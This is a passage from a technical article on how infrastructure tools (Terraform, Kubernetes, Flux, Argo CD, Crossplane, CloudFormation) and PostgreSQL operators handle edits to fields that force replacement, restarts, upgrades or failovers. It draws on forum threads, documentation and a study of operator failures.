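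wshao12, in *When moved block wants to force replace the destination resource and destroy*, tried to move an IBM database and upgrade it from version 12 to 14 at the same time. Terraform planned to replace the database at the new address and destroy the one at the old address. A reply advised reaching a plan with no changes before adding the `moved` block, since several simultaneous changes are hard to tell apart. The user eventually removed the old database's entry from the state file and imported the new instance. A rename is easiest to review in its own pull request, because any addition or destruction in its plan is then an error.

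### Unknown values and spreading replacements

One replacement can cause others. The configuration below defines a database server, a separate disk (an EBS volume) for its data, and an attachment that connects the two:

```hcl
resource "aws_instance" "db" {
  ami           = data.aws_ami.ubuntu.id
  instance_type = "t3.micro"
}

resource "aws_ebs_volume" "data" {
  availability_zone = aws_instance.db.availability_zone
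  size              = 1100
}

resource "aws_volume_attachment" "data" {
  device_name = "/dev/sdf"
  volume_id   = aws_ebs_volume.data.id
  instance_id = aws_instance.db.id
}
```

Keeping the data on a separate volume should let it outlive the server. With these references it does not:

1. The lookup returns a new image, so Terraform plans to replace the server. AWS will choose the new server's ID and its *availability zone*, the group of data centres in which it runs. Both values become "known after apply".
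2. The volume takes its zone from the server. A volume cannot move to another zone, so the attribute forces replacement. Terraform has no way to know during planning that the new zone will match the old one, and it plans to replace the volume.
3. The new volume will also have an unknown ID. The attachment refers to the volume by ID and cannot switch to another one, so Terraform replaces the attachment too.

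The plan ends with "3 to add, 0 to change, 3 to destroy", and again the text diff contains nothing about the three objects. During the apply, Terraform deletes the attachment, the volume and the server, in that order, before it creates their replacements. AWS may well put the new server in the old zone, but Terraform will have deleted the volume before it can read the new server's zone.

The forum thread *Terraform plan wants to recreate all of my infrastructure* contains this kind of plan for a 1,100-gigabyte volume named `dev_db`. The plan shows the volume's zone changing from `us-west-1b` to "known after apply" and marks that line as forcing replacement. The block set `final_snapshot` to true, so AWS would have saved a copy, but the new volume would have started empty.

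To keep Terraform from replacing the volume too, the engineer can write the zone as a fixed value in both blocks. The zone is then known during planning, so Terraform replaces only the server and the attachment. Ignoring changes to the volume's zone would also save the data, but the new server might start in a different zone, where it could not use the volume.

Module upgrades can force replacements through a longer chain of changes. In *eks terraform upgrade issue*, a user upgraded a module for Amazon's managed Kubernetes service, EKS, from version 17.24.0 to 20.34.0. The cluster's `role_arn`, which identifies the role that grants its permissions, became "known after apply", and this forced Terraform to replace the cluster. Someone replied that changes in the module's structure were the cause. For example, if the new version had renamed the block for the role, Terraform would have planned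 a new role whose identifier was not yet known.

Smaller upgrades can also cause unrequested replacements. Gruntwork's *There is a backward incompatibility in terraform-aws-service-catalog* reports that Terraform planned to re-create a cluster's groups of worker machines because the new version had added a placeholder resource to the dependency chain. Gruntwork's workaround was to apply the placeholder alone first.

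Some configurations use the lifecycle setting `replace_triggered_by` so that replacing one resource also replaces another. If the setting refers to a whole resource, Terraform replaces the dependent object even when that resource is only updated in place.

### Provider upgrades

A new provider version can change how Terraform reads an unchanged configuration. The text diff then shows a new version number, perhaps only in the *lock file*, which records the exact provider versions Terraform has selected.

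blgm, in *Upgrade v2.2.1 -> v3.4.0 forces replacement*, reported such a case for HashiCorp's random provider, which generates passwords and stores them in the state file. The configuration required at least two capital letters in a password and had not changed. After the upgrade, Terraform planned a new password:

```text
      ~ min_upper = 0 -> 2 # forces replacement
```

The 0 came from converting the old state entry to the new format. Upgrading first to 3.3.2 and then to 3.4.0 kept the password. The provider's move to the newer plugin framework probably explains the difference. With the older library, the provider converts a state entry one version at a time, while the framework requires a function for each old version that converts it directly to the current one, as HashiCorp's *state upgrade* describes. A function for the oldest format could therefore omit a value that the step-by-step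 conversion had filled in. HashiCorp fixed the missing value in version 3.4.2, in September 2022.

That release had a similar fault. In *random_password Showing Unexpected Plan 3.3.2 to 3.4.2*, users upgrading from 3.3.2 reported unexpected changes in another password attribute, and the maintainers had to release a further fix. In *3.4.x still has a resource replacement bug*, ohookins reported trouble with a randomly generated database user name. RDS cannot change a database's master user name after creation, so if a configuration uses a generated name for it, Terraform replaces the database too when that name changes.

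For EKS, the best-documented problem concerns `bootstrap_cluster_creator_admin_permissions`, an attribute in the `access_config` block. It determines whether the person who creates a cluster becomes its administrator, and it matters only at creation. If the configuration had no `access_config` block, the AWS provider recorded the value as false. *bootstrap_cluster_creator_admin_permissions value fix* (sasidhar-aws, 2024) reports that when users later added the block to an existing cluster, Terraform planned to re-create the cluster. The fix makes the provider record true instead, so users can add the block in place.

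Before that correction reached users in July 2024, a widely used EKS module adopted a workaround. In May, Brites (2024) added the attribute to the module's `ignore_changes` list so that people could upgrade the module and import existing clusters. The first version of the rule ignored the whole `access_config` block, which also contains the cluster's authentication mode. Two weeks later, terraform-aws-modules (2024) narrowed the rule. Until then, a user who edited the authentication mode of an existing cluster could have seen a plan with no change.

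The provider's fix did not cover every case. *Allow unsetting the bootstrap_cluster_creator_admin_permissions* (bryantbiggs, September 2024) is a draft change for users who remove the attribute after setting it to true. Its test failed because Terraform still re-created the cluster.

The provider release with the July fix, version 5.58.0, also introduced `bootstrap_self_managed_addons`, which controls whether EKS installs its default networking components in a new cluster. *Add support for bootstrapSelfManagedAddons flag in aws_eks_cluster resource* (bdalpe, 2024) notes that the provider sends the value only at creation and cannot read it back from AWS. Terraform can therefore compare the configuration only with its own state file. According to terraform-aws-modules' *Upgrade from v20.x to v21.x*, when the EKS module later fixed the value at false, its maintainers made Terraform ignore changes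 to it so that existing clusters would not need to be re-created. Anyone who manages a cluster without the module has to add the same rule.

A provider release can also change which attributes force replacement. HashiCorp's *terraform-provider-aws v5.58.0* lists a bug fix that adds `ForceNew` to the deployment targets of one CloudFormation resource. The same release makes a cache service's usage limits updatable in place. Defaults can change too. Scalr's *AWS Provider v6.0* reports that version 6.0 of the provider made Redshift data warehouses encrypted and closed to public access by default, which affects configurations that omit those settings.

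### Pinning a provider version

A team can *pin* a provider, meaning that it allows only one version:

```hcl
terraform {
  required_providers {
    aws = {
      source  = "hashicorp/aws"
      version = "5.58.0"
    }
  }
}
```

A looser constraint such as `~> 5.58` accepts any later 5.x release. If the team commits the lock file, Terraform keeps using the recorded version until someone runs `terraform init -upgrade`. Either way, the provider's behaviour changes only when someone deliberately upgrades it. Pinning does not prevent other causes of replacement, such as a new machine image or a shifted list, which change the plan under any provider version.

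A team that pins its provider version also misses fixes and new features. HashiCorp's *terraform-provider-aws v6.59.0*, from August 2026, again adds arguments for EKS clusters. HashiCorp has published roughly one minor release a week since version 6.0 came out in June 2025. A team that waits a year therefore has to upgrade across dozens of releases at once, and blgm lost the password only when making a large version jump.

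HashiCorp's *Manage Terraform provider upgrades* therefore recommends upgrading often, in a separate pull request, and running a plan after each small change. Nobody has edited any infrastructure in such a pull request, so a reviewer can question every replacement in the plan. This review should happen before the apply, because restoring the old version number may not work afterwards. HashiCorp's *How to Upgrade AWS Provider Version in HCP Terraform* shows a case where a newer provider has already written the state, and Terraform stops with an error until the user selects the newer version again.

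## How other systems treat a field that cannot be changed

The encryption setting of an RDS database is an *immutable field*, which means its value can't be changed once the object exists. When someone edits such a field, Terraform replaces the object, Kubernetes rejects the edit, and Crossplane stores the edit without acting on it. CloudFormation also replaces the object, but creates the new one before deleting the old one. The GitOps controllers Flux and Argo CD have options to delete the object when Kubernetes rejects an edit.

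### Kubernetes rejects the edit

A StatefulSet runs a group of Pods that each keep a fixed name and their own storage. The example in Kubernetes' *StatefulSets* is named `web` and has three Pods. Its `volumeClaimTemplates` field describes the persistent volume claim that each Pod receives, here with 1 GiB of space. Suppose the application needs more:

```diff
   volumeClaimTemplates:
   - metadata:
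       name: www
     spec:
       resources:
         requests:
-          storage: 1Gi
+          storage: 10Gi
```

How-To Geek's *How to resize a Kubernetes StatefulSet's volumes* makes this edit and shows the API server's answer, abridged here:

```text
spec: Forbidden: updates to statefulset spec for fields other than (...) are forbidden
```

The full message lists the few fields that can change, such as the number of replicas and the Pod template, but does not name the field that caused the error. The cluster stays as it was. A server-side dry run goes through the same validation, so a team that runs one on each pull request sees the error before merging.

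The usual workaround deletes the StatefulSet and leaves its Pods running. *How to resize the persistent volumes of a kubernetes statefulset* (2024) does this for a Redis database with three replicas. For `web`, the steps would be:

1. Enlarge the existing claims `www-web-0`, `www-web-1` and `www-web-2` one by one. The storage class, a cluster-wide object that defines a type of storage, has to allow expansion.
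2. Save the StatefulSet's description to a file, change the size in the template, and remove the status section.
3. Run `kubectl delete statefulset web --cascade=orphan`.
4. Submit the edited file. The new StatefulSet finds the running Pods by their labels and takes them over.

Between the last two steps the application keeps working, but no controller would replace a Pod that failed. Without the option in the third step, deleting the StatefulSet also deletes all its Pods, according to Kubernetes' *Delete a StatefulSet*. The volumes remain by default, so forgetting the option causes an outage rather than a loss of data.

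Some instructions omit the option. Lucidworks' *Error UPGRADE FAILED cannot patch classic rest service with kind StatefulSet* advises customers whose upgrade fails with this error to delete the StatefulSet and run the upgrade again. A customer who follows this advice as written stops the service until the upgrade re-creates it.

An operator can also automate the workaround. MOCO, an operator for MySQL databases, also has a `volumeClaimTemplates` field in its custom resource. According to MOCO's *Change the volumeClaimTemplates*, when a user edits that field, the operator deletes the StatefulSet as `--cascade=orphan` would, leaving the working Pods in place, and then re-creates it. The edit therefore succeeds, although Kubernetes would have rejected it on the StatefulSet itself.

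### Flux and Argo CD can delete and re-create the object

If Flux submits the edited StatefulSet, the API server rejects it as it would for anyone else. Flux reports a failed reconciliation and tries again later. Flux's *Kustomization* describes a `force` option that changes this. A Kustomization is the Kubernetes object that tells Flux which directory of a repository to apply:

```yaml
# clusters/production/shop.yaml
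kind: Kustomization
spec:
  path: ./apps/shop
  prune: true
  force: true
```

With `force: true`, Flux replaces an object whenever an update fails because of an immutable field. The option is off by default and covers every object in the directory Flux applies. A StatefulSet might be defined in `apps/shop/database.yaml`, so an engineer who edits its storage size has no reason to open the file that contains `force`, which may be in a different repository.

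Flux recommends the option only as a temporary measure, for example while changing the labels by which a Deployment selects its Pods. If someone forgets to remove it, it still applies months later when a colleague edits the StatefulSet. Flux then deletes the old StatefulSet and its three Pods and creates new ones. The new Pods have the same names as the old ones, so they reuse the existing 1 GiB claims, and the edit causes an outage without adding any storage. If the team has also configured Kubernetes to delete the claims along with the StatefulSet, the new Pods can start with empty 10 GiB volumes.

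As a safer alternative, Flux accepts the label or annotation `kustomize.toolkit.fluxcd.io/force: enabled` on a single object, and the Flux documentation recommends removing it after the change. This puts the setting in the same file as the edited field, but a reviewer can still miss it because a text diff usually shows only a few unchanged lines around each edit.

By default, Argo CD runs `kubectl apply`, and a change to an immutable field makes the sync (its term for applying the repository's files) fail. Argo CD's *Sync Options* describes `Replace=true`, which uses `kubectl replace` instead. A team can set it for one object or for every object in an *Application*, Argo CD's counterpart to the Kustomization. *Sync Options* warns that this may require objects to be re-created and cause an outage. It would probably not help with the StatefulSet, because the API server still checks immutable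 fields on an ordinary replace request.

Adding `Force=true` gets past that check. Kubernetes' *kubectl replace* describes a forced replacement as deleting the resource and then re-creating it. Argo CD's documentation puts `Force=true,Replace=true` in an annotation on the object and suggests it for Jobs that should run again at every sync. Flux's option takes effect only after a rejection, whereas Argo CD would delete and re-create a StatefulSet with this annotation even if the new description changed no immutable field. During an automatic sync, Argo CD by default applies every object in the Application, so an edit to another object could trigger the StatefulSet's deletion.

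| Setting | Where a team sets it | When it deletes an object |
|---|---|---|
| Flux `force: true` | On the Kustomization, for all its objects | After a rejected change to an immutable field |
| Flux `force: enabled` | On the object | After a rejected change to an immutable field |
| Argo CD `Replace=true` | On the Application or the object | Not routinely, but Argo CD warns that it may require re-creation |
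| Argo CD `Force=true,Replace=true` | On the object | Whenever Argo CD syncs the object |
| Argo CD `force: true` | In a single sync operation | When an update still conflicts after five retries |

All of these are off by default. The last one, which Argo CD documents separately, is part of the sync request rather than the application's description, so a reviewer could read every file in the repository and not find it.

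Forced replacement is also hard to preview. In the copy of kubectl's source code that NetApp publishes, `kubectl replace` stops with an error if a user combines `--force` with `--dry-run`. A dry run of an ordinary update would return the immutable-field error, which a reviewer may take to mean that the change cannot go through. Argo CD can require manual confirmation before it prunes an object or deletes one along with its Application, but *Sync Options* lists no such confirmation for forced replacement.

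These options can also delete resources outside the cluster. Google's Config Connector represents Google Cloud resources as Kubernetes objects, and its own check rejects changes to their immutable fields. Since October 2023, Flux has recognised those rejections and deleted and re-created the objects if they carry the `force` annotation. Deleting an object that represents a cloud database normally deletes the database too.

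### Crossplane keeps the existing object

Crossplane, like Config Connector, manages cloud resources through Kubernetes objects. The `forProvider` field holds the cloud resource's settings. Crossplane's *Managed resources* uses the region of an RDS database as its example of an immutable field. If a user changes the region, Kubernetes accepts and stores the edit, but Crossplane does not apply it. The documentation contrasts this with Terraform and states that Crossplane "never deletes a resource based on a `forProvider` change".

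The database is safe, but the repository now gives the wrong region for it. A dry run would not have revealed the problem, because the API server accepts the new value. The problem appears only when the provider tries to act on the edit.

Developers generate many Crossplane providers from Terraform providers, whose rules call for replacing the object when a field that cannot be changed is edited. Users of these Crossplane providers may therefore see Terraform's own error. A reply in the Equinix forum thread *Crossplane Metal provider* discusses the error that appears when an object has `prevent_destroy` set but the plan requires destroying it. The replier had seen the same error in reports about providers for AWS, Azure and others. Crossplane's generated configuration evidently sets `prevent_destroy`, so the plan fails before anything happens to the object.

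The message is confusing to someone who has never written a Terraform file or asked for a deletion. Even the person who replied expected Crossplane to delete and re-create the resource, perhaps repeatedly, which is the opposite of the documented rule.

To get a database in the new region, the user has to delete the Kubernetes object and create it again. By default, Crossplane deletes the cloud resource when the object is deleted. If the provider supports `managementPolicies`, a list of the actions Crossplane may take on the resource, a team can prevent this by leaving `Delete` out of the list.

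Flux's `force` has no effect on the region edit in Crossplane, because Flux replaces an object only when Kubernetes rejects the update, and Kubernetes accepts this one. Argo CD's `Force=true,Replace=true` deletes the Kubernetes object whether or not the update would be accepted, and Crossplane then deletes the database. This is consistent with Crossplane's rule, because the deletion was triggered by the object's removal and not by a changed field, even though the engineer only edited a field.

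### CloudFormation replaces the object and can keep the old one

CloudFormation replaces objects automatically, as Terraform does. AWS's reference pages list the effect of updating each property: no interruption, some interruptions, or replacement. For an RDS database, changing `StorageEncrypted` requires replacement, while changing the server size in `DBInstanceClass` causes some interruptions. A reviewer who looks up `DBInstanceClass` can learn about the restart, which Terraform's plan doesn't show.

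The reviewer still has to look it up. *Understanding CloudFormation updates* warns that replacement can be "a very unwelcome surprise" if the object is a database or an important server. To see the effect of a particular edit, a user can create a *change set*, CloudFormation's counterpart to a Terraform plan. For each object it would modify, the change set gives a value for `Replacement`:

- `True` means that CloudFormation will replace the object.
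- `False` means that it will update the existing one.
- `Conditional` means that the answer depends on something CloudFormation can determine only during the update, such as a value that another object will supply.

Terraform has no equivalent of `Conditional`, which is why it planned a definite replacement for the `dev_db` volume when the zone was unknown. CloudFormation can wait until it has the value to determine whether a replacement is needed. This may save an object that Terraform would have destroyed, but the person approving the change set has to do so without knowing whether the object will be replaced.

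The replacement itself runs in a different order from Terraform's default. According to AWS, CloudFormation creates the new object, points other objects' references to it, and then deletes the old one. AWS (2019) added a setting for that last step:

```yaml
Database:
  Type: AWS::RDS::DBInstance
  UpdateReplacePolicy: Snapshot
  Properties:
    StorageEncrypted: true
    # other settings
```

With `Snapshot`, CloudFormation saves a copy of the old object before deleting it, if its type supports snapshots. With `Retain`, it leaves the old object in place. The general default is `Delete`. AWS's *UpdateReplacePolicy attribute* limits the setting to replacements during an update. A separate attribute, `DeletionPolicy`, applies when someone removes the object from the template, so a team that has set only `DeletionPolicy` may wrongly believe it has covered both cases.

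Neither `Retain` nor `Snapshot` moves any data into the new database. With `Retain`, the old database keeps running with all its rows while the application connects to an empty one. The team can recover by pointing the application back to the old database, which is much quicker than restoring a snapshot, but there is still an outage.

### Automatic replacement or refusal

The argument for automatic replacement is that it prevents the differences that build up when engineers change running servers by hand. After two years of manual fixes, ten web servers that started out identical may all differ, and nobody can rebuild any of them from its written description. If every change instead produces a new server from the same image and configuration, those differences don't accumulate. A tool can then replace the old server automatically, because everything on it is in the description.

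Automatic replacement also fits the purpose of a declarative interface, which Lublinsky and colleagues described as letting users define only the end state. A user in the Flux discussion *allow the option to specify kubectl to replace instead of apply* wanted this for a group of Kubernetes worker machines managed through Crossplane. Changing the machines' size required new machines, but Crossplane would not replace the existing ones. The user wrote, "my only option right now for recreation is to comment out the manifest". The engineer then has to delete and recreate the machines by hand through edits to the manifest, which was supposed to make such steps unnecessary.

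Supporters of refusal reply that the description of a database does not include its contents, so an empty PostgreSQL server and one with ten years of orders can have the same description. The Kubernetes documentation similarly describes the Pods of a StatefulSet as "not interchangeable", even though they come from the same specification. Kubernetes keeps their volumes after deletion for the sake of data safety, "which is generally more valuable than an automatic purge".

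Kubernetes does replace the Pods themselves. When an engineer changes the container image in a StatefulSet, the controller by default deletes and re-creates the Pods one at a time, starting with the highest-numbered, and waits for each new Pod to be ready before it continues. Each new Pod attaches to the volume of the one it replaced. If a new Pod never becomes ready, the controller stops and the remaining Pods keep running the old version. Kubernetes can therefore replace programs automatically and preserve their data, provided the two are separate objects.

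Refusing a change can also cause problems, as it does with the StatefulSet volume template. A user in *StatefulSet volumeClaimTemplates cannot be updated after creation* accepts that changing existing volumes is hard, but asks why Kubernetes also forbids a change that would affect only future ones. Editing the template alone would not endanger any stored data. Red Hat's *Allow Safe Volume Expansion via StatefulSet volumeClaimTemplates Updates*, an open feature request, likewise asks for the template to accept larger sizes, and cites the overhead and risk of deleting and re-creating the StatefulSet. Because Kubernetes refuses the edit, people delete the StatefulSet by hand, which stops the application if they omit `--cascade=orphan`.

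Rejecting a change to an immutable field can also block unrelated changes in the same update. In June 2026, Tuist fixed a controller that rewrote the volume template at every reconciliation. Some of its StatefulSets still had an older template, so Kubernetes rejected the whole update each time, including new container images. The corrected controller does not change the template. It enlarges the claims directly and rejects requests to shrink them.

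A purpose-built procedure like this is better for enlarging a volume than replacement or refusal, because the user gets the requested size and keeps the data. Shrinking a volume is harder. CloudKitchens' *Swapping Disks in Kubernetes for Fun and Profit* notes that Kubernetes has no mechanism for shrinking a volume or changing its type, and that the proposal for volume expansion excluded shrinking because it is complex. The company built its own system for swapping disks. For a team without such a system, an error is better than having the disk replaced with a smaller, empty one.

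Automatic replacement suits web servers that store nothing locally, Jobs that can safely run again, and worker machines whose applications can move elsewhere first. Even for these, replacing all the copies at once causes an outage that gradual replacement would avoid. Refusing the edit suits databases, disks, message queues and other objects that hold something irreplaceable, such as an encryption key or a network address that customers have written into their own systems.

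An object's type does not always show whether it is safe to replace. A virtual server's disk may be empty or may hold a company's only copy of its accounts, and a tool cannot determine which from the configuration. Replacing the server by mistake could destroy the accounts, while refusing by mistake only delays an engineer. It is therefore safer for the tool to refuse by default and to allow replacement through a setting on individual objects. Flux's annotation works this way, whereas `force: true` on a Kustomization allows replacement of every object in the directory, including any added later.

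## PostgreSQL operators: upgrades, restarts and failovers started by a field

When a user edits a custom resource, Kubernetes usually accepts the edit without replacing the object. The operator then acts on the application itself. For a database, it may stop every server, restart the servers one at a time, or switch writes to a different server.

CloudNativePG is an open-source operator for PostgreSQL. Its custom resource, `Cluster`, describes a group of PostgreSQL servers, each in its own Pod with its own storage. One server, the *primary*, accepts writes. The others are *replicas*, which continuously copy the primary's data and can take over if it fails.

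### A new major version in CloudNativePG

CloudNativePG's *PostgreSQL upgrades* takes a three-server cluster from PostgreSQL 16 to 18 with this edit:

```diff
 spec:
-  imageName: ghcr.io/cloudnative-pg/postgresql:16-minimal-trixie
+  imageName: ghcr.io/cloudnative-pg/postgresql:18-minimal-trixie
```

In CloudNativePG, a user can start a major PostgreSQL upgrade by changing only the version number in the container image's tag. EDB's *Offline In-place Major Upgrades with CloudNativePG* (2025), a blog post from the company that develops the operator, describes the edit as "just a tag replacement in the YAML manifest". The operator has supported these upgrades since version 1.26.

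Once the edit reaches the cluster, the operator carries out these steps:

1. It shuts down all three Pods, so that nothing writes to the data files.
2. It records the old version and image in the object's status section.
3. It creates a Job that works on the primary's storage. The Job checks that the new programs and the existing files fit a major upgrade, creates new directories, and runs PostgreSQL's own conversion tool, `pg_upgrade`. If that succeeds, the Job replaces the original directories with the upgraded ones.
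4. It deletes the persistent volume claims of the two replicas.
5. It starts the primary again, now on version 18.
6. It creates two new replicas and copies the primary's data to them.

Applications cannot use the database from the first step until the primary is back, because the operator stops the replicas as well as the primary. The conversion can be quick even for a large database, since the operator runs `pg_upgrade` in a mode that links to the existing data files instead of copying them. Rebuilding the replicas requires a full copy, which CloudNativePG warns can take a long time.

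While that copying goes on, the old replicas are gone and the new ones are incomplete. The old backups cannot restore the database to any moment after the upgrade, because *point-in-time recovery* (restoring a backup and replaying the logged changes up to a chosen moment) does not work across major versions. Until the first new replica or backup is complete, anything the application has written since the upgrade exists only on the primary's volume.

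Some of the remaining work is manual. CloudNativePG tells users to take a new base backup (a full copy of the database files) as soon as possible. It also suggests running PostgreSQL's `ANALYZE` command, because `pg_upgrade` does not transfer the statistics PostgreSQL uses to plan queries. PostgreSQL 18's version transfers most of these statistics, but not all. If the new image contains newer versions of PostgreSQL extensions, `pg_upgrade` may also leave a script named `update_extensions.sql` on the primary. Until an administrator runs it, the database's records of those extensions will not match the newer code the server has loaded.

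The backup archive can need attention before the upgrade starts. PostgreSQL writes every change to a *write-ahead log*, and a backup system stores copies of the log files. `pg_upgrade` resets the timeline number that forms part of those files' names to 1, so new log files may overwrite old ones in the archive. Some backup plugins keep the two versions apart automatically. The Barman Cloud plugin does not, and its users have to change a second line in the same edit:

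```diff
-  imageName: ghcr.io/cloudnative-pg/postgresql:16-minimal-trixie
+  imageName: ghcr.io/cloudnative-pg/postgresql:18-minimal-trixie
   plugins:
   - name: plugin-barman-cloud
     parameters:
-      serverName: cluster-example-pg16
+      serverName: cluster-example-pg18
```

If an engineer changes only the image, the archive will mix files from both versions, and the team may lose some of the backups it would need to return to version 16. A reviewer cannot see this in the text diff, because the problem is a line the engineer left unchanged.

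### When the upgrade fails

Other unchanged lines can make the upgrade fail. PostgreSQL 17.0 through 17.5 have a bug that stops `pg_upgrade` if `max_slot_wal_keep_size` is set to anything other than -1. The old and new images must also use the same operating-system release, so CloudNativePG does not support changing `bullseye` to `bookworm` in the image tag along with the major version.

To reverse a failed upgrade, a user sets the image back to the old major version. The operator then deletes the failed Job and restarts the cluster on that version. According to CloudNativePG, the upgrade process does not modify the existing data, so this usually works without restoring a backup. But the operator stopped the database before the Job began, so the outage continues until someone notices the failure and reverts the edit, which must first be approved if the repository requires reviews.

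Kubernetes can retry a failed Job automatically, up to the limit set in `backoffLimit`. EDB (2026) set this limit to zero for major upgrades in its own edition of the operator to make those upgrades more reliable.

After a successful upgrade, changing the tag back no longer restores the old database, because the Job has replaced the original directories. As with the RDS upgrade, the team would have to restore a backup from before the upgrade and lose everything written since. CloudNativePG strongly recommends taking a full backup first, but the steps it lists for the operator do not include one.

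Teams that cannot accept the outage can build a second cluster on the new version and transfer the data to it. With PostgreSQL's logical replication, the old cluster stays in service during the transfer.

Other operators handle the same kind of edit differently. According to CYBERTEC's *Major version upgrade*, users of another PostgreSQL operator increase the version number in the manifest, and the operator then runs `pg_upgrade` automatically, with a rolling restart and a brief interruption during the data migration. An engineer who knows one of these operators could therefore misjudge the outage that a version edit causes under the other.

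### Minor versions and server parameters

CloudNativePG uses the same `imageName` field for minor upgrades:

```diff
-  imageName: ghcr.io/cloudnative-pg/postgresql:18.1-minimal-trixie
+  imageName: ghcr.io/cloudnative-pg/postgresql:18.2-minimal-trixie
```

Minor releases do not change the format of the stored data, so the operator can do a *rolling update*. It replaces the replicas one by one while the primary keeps accepting writes. Then it either restarts the primary or performs a *switchover*, a planned handover in which an updated replica becomes the primary. In both cases, writes stop briefly and applications lose their connections to the old primary. Because minor releases of the same major version are compatible in both directions, the team can return to 18.1 through another rolling update.

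A changed server parameter can have the same effect. PostgreSQL reads `max_connections`, the limit on simultaneous connections, only when it starts. It can load a new value of `work_mem`, which limits the memory for sorting and similar operations, without a restart. Both parameters sit in the same part of the `Cluster` object, and a text diff shows each change as one number replacing another:

```diff
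   postgresql:
     parameters:
-      max_connections: "100"
+      max_connections: "200"
```

| Edit to the `Cluster` object | What the operator does | Interruption | Effect of reverting the edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image `16` to `18` | Stops all servers, converts the data, rebuilds the replicas | The whole database, until the primary restarts | Restores the old version only if the upgrade failed |
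| Image `18.1` to `18.2` | Updates the servers one at a time, the primary last | Brief, when the primary restarts or hands over | Another rolling update |
| `max_connections` | Restarts the servers | Brief, when the primary restarts or hands over | Another restart |
| `work_mem` | Reloads the configuration | None | Another reload |

`primaryUpdateStrategy` controls whether the operator finishes a rolling update by itself. With the default, `unsupervised`, the operator updates the primary once the replicas are ready, using a restart or a switchover depending on `primaryUpdateMethod`. With `supervised`, it updates the replicas and then waits for a person to start the switchover or restart the primary. A team can merge the change in the afternoon and interrupt writes at night, but until then the primary and replicas run different versions or settings.

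`supervised` thus requires a human decision between the merge and the interruption, a step that GitOps otherwise removes. It does not delay changes to the replicas, so applications that read from them can still lose connections right after the merge. The documented procedure for a major upgrade has no similar pause, because the operator stops every server in the first step.

A version change may not touch the file that describes the database. CloudNativePG clusters can take their image from an *image catalogue*, a separate object that lists one image for each major version. Software Heritage, an archive of publicly available source code, uses such a catalogue for its databases. In its *Postgresql Upgrades and Maintenance with CloudNativePG cluster*, an engineer merges the latest catalogue into the repository, and the next Argo CD sync starts a rolling update of the PostgreSQL clusters. One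 edit can therefore restart several databases whose names do not appear in the diff. Software Heritage sets the major version separately, and can do so for each cluster, so a catalogue edit need not start a major upgrade.

### Three failovers in Zalando's operator

A switchover assumes that the chosen replica is fit to become the primary. So does a *failover*, in which a replica takes over because the primary has failed. The developers of Zalando's PostgreSQL operator had to correct its failover code at least three times. Gu traces each fault to a PostgreSQL requirement for safe failover that the developers had not known about.

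In one case, the operator tried to promote a replica that was still starting up, because it did not check that the replica was ready. The promotion failed and the operator never retried, so the database was down with no working primary.

Another fault lost data. The database used *asynchronous replication*, in which the primary confirms a write to the application before any replica has received it, so replicas can be behind the primary by different amounts. In Gu's illustration, one replica has received the whole write-ahead log and the other is one megabyte behind, and the operator promotes the one that is behind. The new primary lacks the writes in that last megabyte, which the old primary had already confirmed to the application. Promoting the up-to-date replica would prevent the loss.

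The third fault involved *synchronous replication*, in which the primary waits for a designated replica before it confirms a write. Only that replica, which has the role `SyncStandby`, can safely take over. The operator did not choose a failover candidate with this role, and the failover failed.

After each failure, the developers added the missing condition to the code and wrote new tests. A user could hardly have prevented the data loss by reading the database's desired state more carefully, because it does not record how far behind each replica currently is. Gu does not link the three faults to particular edits, but an edit that triggers a rolling update can also make an operator choose a new primary, and that choice depends on the same conditions.

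CloudNativePG also had a fault of this kind. When the primary's disk filled up, the operator promoted a replica without checking it for free space. The replica had none either, because it had the same disk capacity and data. According to Gu, the failover made the problem worse.

In June 2026, the first release candidate of CloudNativePG 1.30 added a safeguard against a related danger, two servers acting as primary at once (CloudNativePG, 2026). The operator creates a *lease*, a Kubernetes object that only one server can hold at a time, and a server must hold it before acting as primary (EDB, 2026). This prevents competing promotions, but holding the lease does not prove that a server has received the whole log.

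Some CloudNativePG objects, such as scheduled backups, name the database cluster they belong to. In the same release candidate, the API server rejects edits to that name, just as it rejects edits to a StatefulSet's volume template. Changing the name used to leave the operator's controllers in an inconsistent state, because nobody had defined what such an edit should do.

### Failures across 13 operators

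The Zalando faults are among the 412 operator failures that Gu studied. Gu divides the 215 that arose from an operator's interactions by what the operator was interacting with:

| Other side of the interaction | Failures | Share of the 215 |
|---|---|---|
| The managed system, such as PostgreSQL | 91 | 42% |
| Kubernetes | 65 | 30% |
| The user, through the custom resource | 50 | 23% |
| Other operators in the same cluster | 9 | 5% |

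The managed system accounted for 15 of 20 interaction failures in CloudNativePG and 7 of 20 in Zalando's operator, although both operators manage PostgreSQL. These samples are too small to show that either operator handles PostgreSQL better.

In 58 of the 91 failures involving a managed system, the operator broke a rule about how that system has to be run. Examples include Zalando's missed failover conditions and a MongoDB case in which the operator started a backup before an update to the backup configuration had finished, so the backup used the old settings. In another 15, the operator misread the system's current state. New versions of the managed software caused 11, and the operator mishandled an error from the system in the remaining 7.

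In one of the version failures, Zalando's operator reported an error for PostgreSQL servers that were working properly after an upgrade that appeared to succeed. The operator treated a server as healthy only if its status was `running`, but the new release had introduced `streaming` as another healthy status. Gu calls the release PostgreSQL 3.1, but the number and the status fit Patroni, the failover software that Zalando's operator uses, much better than PostgreSQL.

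Gu found that 64 of the 91 failures could occur only if someone changed the desired state. In 46 of those, the change had to involve a setting specific to the managed system, such as a database parameter, rather than a general one, such as the number of replicas. Of the 91 failures, 37 required a fault in the running system, such as a crash, so at least ten required both an edit and a fault.

Of the interaction failures, 50.2% (108 cases) were complete outages and 3.3% (about seven) lost data. Another 8.8% disabled an important part of the managed system, such as its backups. The operator itself crashed or hung in 18 cases, which Gu considers the least harmful outcome because the managed system keeps running.

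These percentages describe failures that Gu found in a random sample of 100 fixed issues per project, not the probability that an edit will cause an outage. Nobody counted the edits that went well, so the shares would be the same whether users made ten edits or ten thousand for each reported failure.

The selection also favours visible damage. Gu notes that users are less likely to report a wrong setting that produces no error, or a brief interruption during a rolling upgrade or a failover if it ends before they investigate. Complete outages therefore probably make up a larger share of the reported failures than of all failures. The sample would miss the kind of short interruption that a minor upgrade or a changed parameter can cause.

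### A restart every two minutes

An operator can also keep acting after it has reached the desired state. In one of Gu's cases, a user of the Strimzi operator for Kafka, a system that passes messages between applications, set a timeout to 1000 milliseconds:

1. The operator wrote `timeout.ms=1000` to Kafka's configuration and restarted Kafka to load it.
2. At the next reconciliation, it read the setting back from Kafka and received `"1000"`, a piece of text.
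3. It compared the number 1000 with the text "1000", found them unequal, and concluded that Kafka still had the wrong timeout.
4. It wrote the same value and restarted Kafka again, and continued to do so every two minutes.

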